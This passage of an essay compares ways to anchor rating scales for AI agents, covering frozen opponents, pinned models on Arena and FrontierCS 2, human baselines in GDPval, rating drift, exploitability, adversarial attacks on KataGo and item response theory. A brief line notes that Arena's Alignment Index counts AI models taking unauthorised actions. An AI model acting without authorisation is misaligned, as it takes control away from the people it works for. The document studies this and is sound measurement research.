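| DORA | 13% | 13% |

The agents ranked in the same order among humans as among the frozen agents, except for the two versions of Diplodocus, which were nearly level in both tests. It is less clear whether the gaps between agents carried over. BRBot trailed Diplodocus by about 10 percentage points among the frozen agents but only 3 or 4 among humans. Each result among humans had a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain the change.

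This is good evidence for using frozen opponents, but the choice of opponents contributed to the result. All eight baselines drew on models of human play, so their play resembled that of the people in the tournament. Five of them also used the same planning method as Diplodocus. DORA, which learned without any human games, does very well among copies of itself. A frozen population of DORAs would have given an equally stable scale, but would probably have predicted results against people much less accurately.

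### A pinned model

Freezing a whole population is expensive, so most leaderboards for general-purpose AI fix one model's score and let other models enter and leave. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng et al., 2026) did this in October 2026 with 48 research tasks in computer science. Nearly all of the tasks give an AI agent the code behind a published paper, with the paper's contribution deleted, and ask it to write a replacement that beats the original. The scale sets Kimi K2.7 to 0 and counts ten points per logit, so an agent ten points above another has about 2.7 times the odds of beating the original code on any given measure, if luck in the run is equal.

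Kimi K2.7 was run alongside the 12 ranked agents only to provide the scale's zero. Its strength is an estimate based on one run at each task. Mang and colleagues allowed for this by refitting the scale on 500 random resamples of the tasks and, each time, measuring every agent from that resample's estimate for Kimi K2.7. Kimi K2.7's score has no margin of error because it is zero by definition, but the uncertainty in its estimated strength is included in the other agents' margins. If Kimi K2.7 had unlucky runs, all 12 scores would be too high by the same amount, and the gaps between them would stay the same.

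The scale's zero also depends on how the model was run. Mang and colleagues set it with Kimi K2.7 at medium reasoning effort in version 0.31.0 of Kimi Code, the program that executes the model's commands and submits its work. Anyone who adds agents to the scale later has to keep that whole combination.

Keeping a reference agent fixed is difficult with commercial models, since a provider can change the model behind a name. LMSYS at first pooled the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 under a single name, and found a 49-point gap between them only after separating the two. If an operator had pinned "GPT-4" at 1000 and the provider had then replaced the March version with the June one, every other model would have appeared to gain 49 points.

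The company hosting a model can also affect its scores. Arena lists copies of the image model Seedream 4 as separate models when they run on another company's servers. In August 2026 it replaced the scores of two versions of Cosmos3, another image model, with scores obtained on the developer's own servers. A month earlier it had recomputed Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. Pinning a model therefore requires fixing its weights, its settings and how it is run, as well as its name.

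### Human professionals

People seem a more meaningful anchor than an old model, since most readers want to know how AI compares with a competent person. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) is the best-known attempt to anchor ratings to people. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied assignments from their own work and the finished results, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the human result with a model's, without knowing which is which.

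OpenAI reports how often the model wins or ties. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Counting a tie as a success slightly inflates the model's score. Two equally good workers who tie a tenth of the time would each score 55%, so 50% is a little below parity.

The human work in GDPval is a set of stored files, so it can't get better or worse. It is a frozen opponent, with the same weakness as the football players' opponents. Suppose graders judge 220 tasks once each, with no ties. Going from 110 wins to 111 changes the implied Elo gap over the professionals by about 3 points, while going from 218 to 219 changes it by 121. Near the top, one grader's opinion on one task can therefore move the gap more than many real improvements would. At 220 wins there is no finite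 gap. If a model nearly always wins, the test establishes that it is better than the professionals at these tasks, but not by how much, or whether its successor is better still.

Evaluators could then compare models directly with one another on the same tasks, and place the human results at the far end of the chain of comparisons. Or they could choose stronger humans as a new anchor. Either way, the old percentage can no longer be used to measure progress.

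A test's maintainers can also change which humans serve as its reference. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records such a change in a series of game-like reasoning tests that score AI systems against people. Until April 2026 the human baseline on each level was the second-best human, and since then it has been the median human. The same update raised the maximum score on a level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the baseline. After the update, a system could score higher without playing any differently. The time horizon avoids the ceiling on win rates by using a different measure of human work, the time people take to do a task.

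### Drift in chess and on Codeforces

Human players can't serve as fixed references, because they improve, age and retire. Without fixed references, a rating scale can drift, as in chess. If everyone has the same K, a player who enters at 1200, improves to 1600 and retires has taken 400 points from the other players. If this happens often, the average rating falls even though nobody plays worse. Chess players call this deflation, and it means that a rating of 1500 requires more skill than it used to.

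Inflation comes from the opposite imbalance. Weak players may enter with generous ratings, lose points to regular players and leave. Organisers also give newcomers a larger K so that their ratings catch up with their skill. If a junior with a K of 40 beats an equally rated adult with a K of 20, the junior gains 20 points and the adult loses 10, so the game creates 10 points. Inflation and deflation can partly offset each other, but nothing guarantees that they will.

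Officials sometimes correct the scale directly. In March 2024 FIDE raised ratings below 2000 by 40% of their distance from 2000, so a player at 1500 moved to 1700. FIDE aimed to undo deflation among weaker players. The change also altered the unit, since a 100-point gap between two such players became a 60-point gap.

Codeforces, a website for programming contests, corrects for inflation after every contest. Its ratings are similar to Elo's, but each contestant's rating change depends on their place among many contestants. According to a 2015 description by its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, the site first shifts all the changes from a contest so that they add up to slightly less than zero. Then, if a group of the highest-rated contestants has gained points overall, the site lowers everyone's change by enough to cancel that gain, up to a limit of 10 points.

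Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, used these ratings to study how AI affects the way programmers learn, following 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025. He considers the scale roughly stable across years, but points out that ratings don't change if the whole pool improves by the same amount. If every contestant became able to solve problems twice as hard, the finishing order would stay the same, and so would every rating. The correction keeps the ratings steady by assuming that the leading group as a whole has not improved, so it can't test that assumption.

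This limits what Yao can conclude from the ratings. After ChatGPT's release, a style of practice that suggests heavy AI use was associated with rating gains about 18 points smaller among users with no link to elite contests. This means that these users lost ground to their peers, but not necessarily that they became worse programmers. For a measure that doesn't depend on peers, Yao used the number of problems that teams solved at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, adjusted for differences in difficulty between years.

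Yao also cites a finding that training with computers raised chess players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Such a gain can appear in ratings only while some players benefit more than others. If all players improved equally, their ratings would stay the same.

On Codeforces, even the identity of the agents is uncertain. In September 2024 the site banned AI tools during contests, but it does not enforce the ban. Some accounts may now represent a person working with a model, still under the name and rating history of the person alone.

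### How Arena's scale has moved

Arena's models don't age, but its scale has still changed. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, LMArena, as Arena was then called, explains that it normally multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1000. It calls this rescaling purely cosmetic, and no prediction depends on it. But the 1000 keeps the same meaning over time only if a coefficient of zero always refers to the same ability.

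The example that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's leaderboards, doesn't fix any model's rating in advance. It computes ratings from a set of votes and the number of models. With votes released in July 2025, it rates OpenAI's o3 at 1079. In 2023, LMArena's site rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1201. The two calculations have different zeros, so the 122-point gap doesn't mean that o3 is the weaker model.

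Arena has since added anchors to its newer leaderboard for agents, which scores models on signals from real working sessions, such as whether a task succeeded. In August 2026, Arena (2026) gave those scores as a percentage of "net improvement", and Claude Opus 5 at high effort ranked first of 49 models with +12.19%. A model could lose points on that scale only because the field improved. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a November 18 announcement that Arena now scores models relative to a set of established models, so a change in the field's average no longer lowers their scores. On the new scale, Arena gives Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort 1,246 for coding.

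A set of anchors is safer than a single one, because a problem with one model shifts the scale only in proportion to that model's share. But a set still holds only the models fixed, and the score also depends on who votes, what prompts they write and the rules that turn their behaviour into numbers. Arena has changed all of these.

The voters changed in September 2025, when Arena began to discard votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. On its video leaderboards, members of a Discord community could once vote on other people's prompts, but by March 2026 only the author of a prompt could vote on it.

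The prompts changed in May 2026, when Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles between two models. It had been converting 10% of such chats since March. These battles begin mid-conversation and contain longer queries, harder prompts and more coding than previous battles. Voters also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the fit to remove that advantage. It warned that some scores would shift slightly as it added the older votes.

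The rules for scoring agents have changed most. Arena's "steerability" signal used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Since September 30, 2026, the signal has covered every turn that Arena can judge, so getting things right the first time counts too. Two weeks later, Arena replaced a measure of how quickly models recover from failed commands with a measure of how often their commands fail, and reported that many models had shifted. In November, it retired a signal for calls to tools that don't exist, because frontier models now rarely make such calls. Arena had said from the start that it would add, modify and retire signals.

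Anchors can correct for some of these changes. If a new rule raised every model's score by the same amount, the anchors' scores would rise too, and subtracting that rise would restore the old numbers. Something close to this happened with Arena's separate Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions. According to Releasebot, a stricter procedure in November found more failures in most models but left the rankings broadly the same. If a new rule helps only some models, subtraction cannot restore the old scale. The steerability change deliberately rewards models that need few corrections. Holding the anchors at their old values then makes the new scores look comparable to the old ones, although they measure something else.

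### Errors along a chain

Even with perfect anchors and unchanging voters, random error grows as operators add up the rating gaps between successive generations of models.

Suppose a chain has 25 links and the gap at each link has an independent standard error of 10 points. The squares of independent standard errors add, so the standard error of the total gap is √(25 × 10²) = 50 points. Even though each link looks precise, the 95% margin on the total is about 98 points either way, roughly the difference between an even record and winning 64% of the time.

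A standard error of 10 points is realistic for one link. LMArena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If all 1,000 were comparisons between two evenly matched models, the standard error of the gap would be 11 points, and reducing it to 10 would take about 1,200 votes. The operator would need about 30,000 votes at every link to have a standard error of 10 points after all 25 links.

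Arena's real network is better than this chain because each model is compared with many others, and errors along different routes partly cancel. Removing old models reduces this benefit by cutting routes between generations. An operator who keeps a few old models in service for many years can compare them directly with much newer ones, so fewer links are needed to cover the same period. However, these comparisons provide little information when one model almost always wins.

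More votes don't reduce errors that all point the same way. If voters favour longer answers, and each generation writes longer answers than the last, every link might exaggerate progress by 10 points. After 25 links, the total would be 250 points too high. Departures from the rule that odds multiply could build up in the same way. In the comparisons by Xu and colleagues described earlier, the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus was 33 points smaller when measured through GPT-4o than when measured directly.

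### The comparison with the kilogram

Defenders of anchors can reply that physical measurement also began with agreed objects. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by around 50 micrograms, and no one could say for certain which had changed. Nobody concluded from this that mass was only a relation between objects and a cylinder. By the same reasoning, a scale of ability can be sound even if the choice of anchor, such as Kimi K2.7, is arbitrary and there is some drift, provided operators monitor it.

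The reply is right that a convention can support an objective scale, but the cylinder worked because of facts about mass that don't hold for comparisons between agents. A balance puts objects in the same order whichever standard weight is on the other side, so replacing the cylinder could change the numbers but not the ranking. The ranking of agents can change even when the anchors stay the same, as in the scissors example.

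Masses also add, so a laboratory can combine known weights to reach a tonne and check the result by another route. An operator can't extend a rating scale this way, because two copies of Kimi K2.7 don't make an agent at a known higher point on the scale. The operator has to find a stronger agent and estimate its distance from the anchor, which introduces errors.

Unlike the mass of a kilogram, which is the same whoever reads the balance, the gap between two models depends on who votes and what they ask. An operator must therefore keep the voters and questions constant as well as the reference agents. The Diplomacy results suggest that anchors work well when the range of ability is modest and the frozen opponents resemble those that matter. The results are much weaker evidence about a gap between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, measured through two dozen intermediate models under rules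 that changed along the way.

The developer of a pinned model can switch it off, leaving evaluators without their reference. The kilogram no longer has this problem because metrologists replaced the metal cylinder that once defined it with a constant of nature, which any well-equipped laboratory can use and no owner can withdraw.

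## The view that an ideal can serve as the yardstick

On this view, a rating measures how far an agent falls short of the optimum, the best result that any agent could achieve, whether or not such an agent exists. The optimum is the closest thing to a constant of nature in the measurement of ability. The rating needs no rivals, and nobody can overtake the optimum or switch it off, but the optimum is difficult to find.

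### Perfect play as zero

In some games, a computer can find a perfect move in every position. One is Hex on small boards, where two players take turns placing stones and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used the program MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to set the zero point of his ratings. He trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and calculated Elo ratings from roughly 700 million games among the snapshots. Those games determined only the differences between ratings, so he then had the best snapshots play MoHex and shifted all the ratings to put MoHex at zero.

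Hex has no draws, and the player who moves first can always force a win. In Jones's study, agents therefore played each other in pairs of games, with each agent moving first once. No agent can win more than half of such games against a perfect player, so no agent's true rating can be above zero. An agent rated −50, which Jones counts as almost perfect, should win 43% of its games against MoHex.

The fixed zero helps to interpret a flat learning curve. Every network in the study improved for a while and then levelled off. A network that levelled off at zero had mastered the game, while one that levelled off at −600 had reached the limit of its size or training. Ratings computed only within the pool would show that both had levelled off, but not that one had mastered the game.

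But perfect play doesn't give different games a common unit. Jones writes that the gap between random and perfect play grows by about 500 Elo for each row and column added to the board, though his fitted curve implies about 270. With either figure, a rating of −500 is much closer to random play on a small board than on a large one.

### Exploitability

In games such as poker, where players hide information and good play involves some randomness, the usual measure of distance from the optimum is exploitability, or how much worse than optimal play an agent does against its worst opponent. For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss,

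expl(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v.

Here π is the agent, π′ is any possible opponent, u(π′, π) is the opponent's average winnings against the agent, and v is what the opponent would win if both sides played optimally. If the players swap seats after each game, v is zero. Exploitability is zero for an optimal agent and positive for every other agent.

Suppose an agent plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. The best strategy against it is to always play rock, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, so the agent's exploitability is 0.4 per round. Exploitability is 1 for an agent that always plays rock and 0 for one that chooses evenly at random.

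Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, is the largest game that people have played competitively for which anyone has brought this number close to zero. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta computed a strategy by having a program play against itself. After each pass through the game, the program favoured the actions that would have most improved its results. They then calculated that the best possible reply to the finished strategy would win an average of 0.000986 big blinds per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 0.75 big blinds per game.

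The strategy isn't quite optimal, so Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved, meaning that even a lifetime of perfect play would not show with 95% confidence that the strategy could be beaten. A flawless opponent who played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million games and expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but luck would typically move that total by about 39,000 in either direction.

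A program with low exploitability does not necessarily win a lot. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues measured both exploitability and winnings for 43 programs from two old competitions, in matches of 1,000 rounds. They also tested newer agents, including the language model Chinchilla.

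| Agent | Average winnings per match | Average loss to its worst opponent among the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| PhasenBott | 232 | 112 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201 | 46 |
| Shofar | 152 | 17 |
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 9 |

Random play is optimal here, but it wins nothing on average because it never takes advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Its loss of 9 in the table is only noise. PhasenBott wins more than Shofar but is much easier to exploit, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders.

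The two orders would agree if results depended only on the difference between two ratings, a condition that Garnelo and colleagues call monotone. The strongest agent would then be the hardest opponent for every other agent, and each agent's distance from the strongest would determine both its rating and its exploitability. The orders can disagree only because some opponents are especially good against particular agents, as in cyclic games.

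### Why chess and Go have neither

No program is known to play chess or full-sized Go perfectly. Computing exact exploitability is also infeasible, because finding the best reply to an agent requires considering every position the game could reach. Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of possible states in Go as about 10^172.

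Evaluators can still find a lower limit, since an agent's exploitability is at least as large as the margin by which any opponent beats it. But this limit depends on how thoroughly they search for strong opponents. Lanctot and colleagues first used the 43 programs as one another's opponents and found an average exploitability of 316. When they trained new opponents to beat each program, the average rose to 420.

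Exact exploitability would also be a poor way to compare programs that always play the same move in the same position in games like chess, which have no hidden information. An opponent who finds one winning game with each colour against such a program can replay those two games forever. The program then has the highest possible exploitability, whether it is weak or the best in the world. The effort needed to find the winning games would be a more informative measure.

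### Judging moves with a strong engine

As a substitute for perfect play, chess researchers use a program much stronger than the players to judge their moves. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth developed this method in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), using Rybka 3. An intrinsic rating depends on the quality of a player's moves rather than the results of the games.

1. The engine gives a value to each legal move in a position, in units of a pawn. Let δ be how much worse a move is than the best one. Regan and Haworth shrink these differences when one side is far ahead, because players then take less care over them.
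2. They describe a player by two numbers, the sensitivity s and the consistency c. If p₀ is the chance of choosing the best move, the chance of choosing another is p₀ raised to the power exp((δ/s)^c).
3. They find the s and c that best fit the moves the player actually chose.
4. They convert s and c to the Elo scale, using the games of players with known ratings.

Suppose a position has only two legal moves, one a tenth of a pawn better than the other. Under the formula, a player with s = 0.1 and c = 0.5 chooses the better move 67% of the time. A more sensitive player, with s = 0.05, chooses it 73% of the time. Because the model accounts for how difficult each choice is, it doesn't penalise players simply for reaching complicated positions.

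This method can detect an improvement shared by a whole pool of players, which game results cannot. Regan and Haworth compared players from different decades who had the same official rating and found that their moves were about equally good. They concluded that chess ratings had inflated little, if at all.

The engine's evaluations only approximate perfect play. Rybka 3 was well above the best humans in 2011, but today's programs are far stronger. When one of them plays a better move than Rybka would, the method counts it as a mistake. The method works only for players clearly weaker than the engine, so it can't rate the strongest program of its day. The engine supplies a fixed standard, but the last step uses an Elo scale from a human pool, so the size of a point depends on the players' official ratings.

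### What attackers found in KataGo

KataGo shows that a highly rated program can still be very exploitable. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. The attacker trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

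They trained another attacker against this patched version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

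A perfect player would win at least half of its games if the two sides took turns moving first. A player that loses 97.3% of its games therefore has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50.

Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This cycle involves a program near the top of the game, where Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles to become rare. Strong players had used KataGo for years without finding the weakness, so its results against them did not reveal it. A person can also exploit the weakness without a computer. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which the bot started with nine extra stones.

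KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table combines results from both groups. A visit is a position that KataGo examines before choosing a move.

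| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Win rate of best attacker tested at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, same defence for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

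Each defence worked against the attackers that KataGo had trained on but failed against new ones. Most of the new attackers used slightly different rings of stones, which human players found no harder to deal with. One used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues also tried replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too.

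The attacker with the 81% win rate needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues use the amount of computing an attack needs as one of their measures of robustness. This measure avoids the problem with exact exploitability, because a program scores better the more computing it takes to attack. It still depends on the attackers, since a better training method could suddenly reduce the computing needed.

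KataGo's rating can still predict its results against ordinary opponents. But a high rating does not show that an agent is close to perfect play, however many games the rating is based on.

### Universal intelligence

Go at least has a definition of perfect play, even if nobody can compute it. There is no obvious equivalent for an agent that might have to write a report, run a laboratory or learn an unfamiliar game. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

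Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, so a game of chess and a maze are different environments.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
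- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

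The result is a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on how any other agent performs. AIXI has the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and how well it fits experience so far, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI serves as the yardstick here, as perfect play does in Hex.

The formula gives higher scores to systems that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a tiny weight. A crude learner that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats them would score higher.

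The weights are the most controversial part. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. The weights also give environments with long descriptions very little influence on the score. Complete mastery of an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe can add at most 2^(−1000). Two agents that both handle simple environments well but differ enormously in difficult ones could therefore have scores that agree to dozens of decimal places.

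Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter accepted this, arguing that a definition should capture the concept as cleanly as possible and that practical tests can then approximate that definition.

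### Approximations

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated environments by writing random programs in a simple programming language with only a few symbols. A program's chance of appearing halves with each extra bit, so the sampling applies the weights without anyone having to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. The test discards programs that run for too long. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled environments.

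One bit in each program determines whether the sign of all its rewards is reversed. A random agent gains as much from one version of a program as it loses from the other, so its AIQ is zero. Legg and Veness took this baseline from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe. It puts zero at the bottom of the scale, unlike Jones's scale for Hex, which has zero at the top.

The tests covered six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked in the expected order, from random action through several simple learners to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly. The order therefore depended on the tester's choice of how long to let the agents learn.

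Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to build time into the test. They wanted a test that could measure a person, an animal or a machine of any speed, and that an examiner could stop at any moment and still get a score. More time would make the score more precise. Their test adapts to the agent's level, so agents don't spend hours on environments that are impossible or trivial for them. It uses only environments that react immediately to the agent's actions and whose expected scores are balanced, and it gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter did.

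It is unclear whether such tests capture what people mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Veness describe a related test on which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. The test used small environments with random transitions between their states, and they suspected that such environments suit algorithms better than people. If they were right, the test measured something real, but not the general ability that separates a person from a short program.

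### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its programming language. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, which is in effect a choice of language. This choice hardly matters for measuring complexity. Any such machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine can add only that length to an environment's complexity. But each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so even a short translation program can make a large difference to an agent's score.

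Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the difference can be. Hutter had earlier helped to propose the measure. One of their constructions starts with any reference machine and defines another that gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment and 0.1% to the old mixture. In that environment, one choice of first action earns the maximum reward forever, and the other earns nothing forever.

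On the new machine, an agent scores above 0.999 if its first action is right and below 0.001 if it is wrong, whatever it does afterwards. Somebody who knows AIXI's first action can define the environment to make that action wrong, so that AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to one. Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable reference machine.

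The new machine can be close to the old one by the usual standard. If the old mixture keeps 0.1% of the weight, each program needs only about 10 extra bits. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it is optimal only for the machine that defines the test.

*Universal Intelligence* had already conceded that changing the reference machine can change the order of agents, and suggested using only very simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposal was to derive a stable distribution over machines from how easily each simulates the others, but no such distribution exists. Another is to require that a machine be easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem.

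Legg and Veness replied empirically. Their reference machine was the first and only one they had tried, and it ranked the agents in a sensible order that survived small changes to its design. This suggests that bad machines may be rare among those a reasonable person would pick. But all the variants were versions of one language, and the agents differed so much in sophistication that almost any fair test might have ranked them in the same order.

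They also reply that agents could practise on sample environments before the test. An agent such as AIXI would then learn which first action leads to ruin and do well on any machine. Practice would protect a good learner from an unlucky choice of machine, but it wouldn't stop a useless agent from scoring well on a machine that rewards doing nothing.

Legg and Veness also considered choosing a machine that resembles the real world, so that each problem would be about as likely in the test as in life. This seems the most promising reply, but it changes what makes the yardstick authoritative. The score would still be independent of the pool, with the same zero and ceiling. But the ranking of agents would depend on somebody's judgement, which can't be derived mathematically, about which problems matter and how much.

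### Whether real numbers are enough

Even with an agreed machine, the measure assumes that a single real number can represent an agent's ability. Samuel Alexander questions this kind of assumption in *The Archimedean Trap* (2020). He mainly objects to using real numbers as rewards, but his argument applies to anything that can be significantly greater than something else, including ability.

Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that if you keep adding steps of a fixed size, however small, you eventually pass any given number. Suppose there is an endless series of agents, each significantly better than the one before, and an additional agent significantly better than all of them. If every significant improvement must be worth at least one point, the scores in the series rise without limit, and no finite score is high enough for the additional agent.

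The growth of functions shows that such a structure is possible. As n increases, n² eventually outgrows n, n³ outgrows n², and so on without end, yet 2^n outgrows them all. Alexander and Bill Hibbard used growth rates to measure agents in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021). In their setting, an agent tries to predict the moves of opponents that try to be unpredictable, and it rates higher if it can defeat opponents whose running times grow faster. An agent that can defeat opponents whose running times grow like 2^n would rank above every agent limited to some power of n.

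Real numbers can still put these agents in the right order. The agent for n could score 0, the agent for n² 1/2, the agent for n³ 2/3, and so on, with 1 for the agent that handles 2^n. But the gaps between scores shrink towards zero even though each step is a significant improvement. Real numbers can represent any single order of agents that computers can run, because there are only as many such agents as there are programs, and real numbers can represent any order of that many things. For these agents, Alexander's argument casts more doubt on the meaning of the distances between scores than on the order itself. A single order can be too long for real numbers to represent only if it includes agents that no computer could run.

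## The view that tasks and agents share one scale

For most of the work given to general-purpose AI systems, nobody knows what optimal performance would look like, but people can usually check whether a system has completed a particular task. On this view, those checks are enough to build a scale. A task takes the place of an opponent, and an agent beats it by completing it. We can then compare two agents that never competed directly and took different tests, as long as other results connect the tests.

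The method is item response theory, which the research group Epoch AI now applies to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams.

### A task as the opponent

The simplest form is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, both in logits, and sets

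P(agent passes task) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

The Rasch model is the Elo formula with the task's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. The only other difference is the unit, the logit, which equals about 174 Elo points. An agent rated 100 Elo points above a task should pass it 64% of the time, the same rate at which it should beat an opponent rated 100 points below it.

This model implies a comparison between agents even though they never face each other. Suppose A has an ability of 2 and B has an ability of 1. On a task of difficulty 0, A passes 88% of the time and B 73%. On a task of difficulty 5, A passes 5% of the time and B 2%. In both cases, A's odds of passing are 2.7 times B's. So when exactly one of them passes, it is A 73% of the time, however hard the task is. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the same win rate for an agent rated one logit above its opponent.

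The gap between A and B therefore doesn't depend on whether the tester chose hard or easy tasks. As with pairwise ratings, this holds only if the model is right, which here means that one number per agent and one per task can account for all the results. If A were better at algebra and B at history, the gap would depend on the mix of questions.

The problem of one-sided results also arises with tasks. There is no finite estimate of ability for an agent that passes every task, or of difficulty for a task that no agent passes.

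### Linking two exams

Exam boards compare students from different years by reusing some questions. Suppose a spring exam and an autumn exam have ten questions in common. The examiners fit each exam separately, setting the average difficulty of its questions to zero. The shared questions have an average difficulty of −0.4 on the spring scale and 0.6 on the autumn scale. Because the questions are the same, the scales must differ by 1.0. The examiners therefore subtract 1.0 from every autumn result, so an ability of 1.5 on the autumn scale becomes 0.5 on the spring scale.

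With ten shared questions, the examiners can also check each one against the others. If nine shift by about 1.0 and the tenth by only 0.2, the tenth has become easier relative to the others, perhaps because some students had seen it before. The examiners can drop it and link the exams through the other nine. This check isn't possible on a leaderboard with a single pinned model.

With AI, tests that have no questions in common can be linked, mostly through the models that take them. A student can't sit dozens of exams, and would learn from each one, but a model with fixed weights can take any number of tests without remembering them. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the ECI uses this overlap, because when several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which benchmark is harder.

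### Stitching two benchmarks by hand

The Rasch formula can also describe whole benchmarks if we treat the share of questions a model gets right as its chance of passing. With two benchmarks, X and Y, we can set the difficulty of X to 0.

1. Model 1 scores 88% on X. The odds are 0.88 to 0.12, or 7.3 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 2. Model 1 is 2 logits above X, so its ability is 2.
2. Model 1 scores 27% on Y. The logarithm of those odds is −1, so Y is 1 logit above Model 1 and has a difficulty of 3.
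3. Model 2 took only Y and scored 50%. Its ability equals Y's difficulty, which is 3.

| | Score on X (difficulty 0) | Score on Y (difficulty 3) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model 2 | Not taken (95% predicted) | 50% | 3 |

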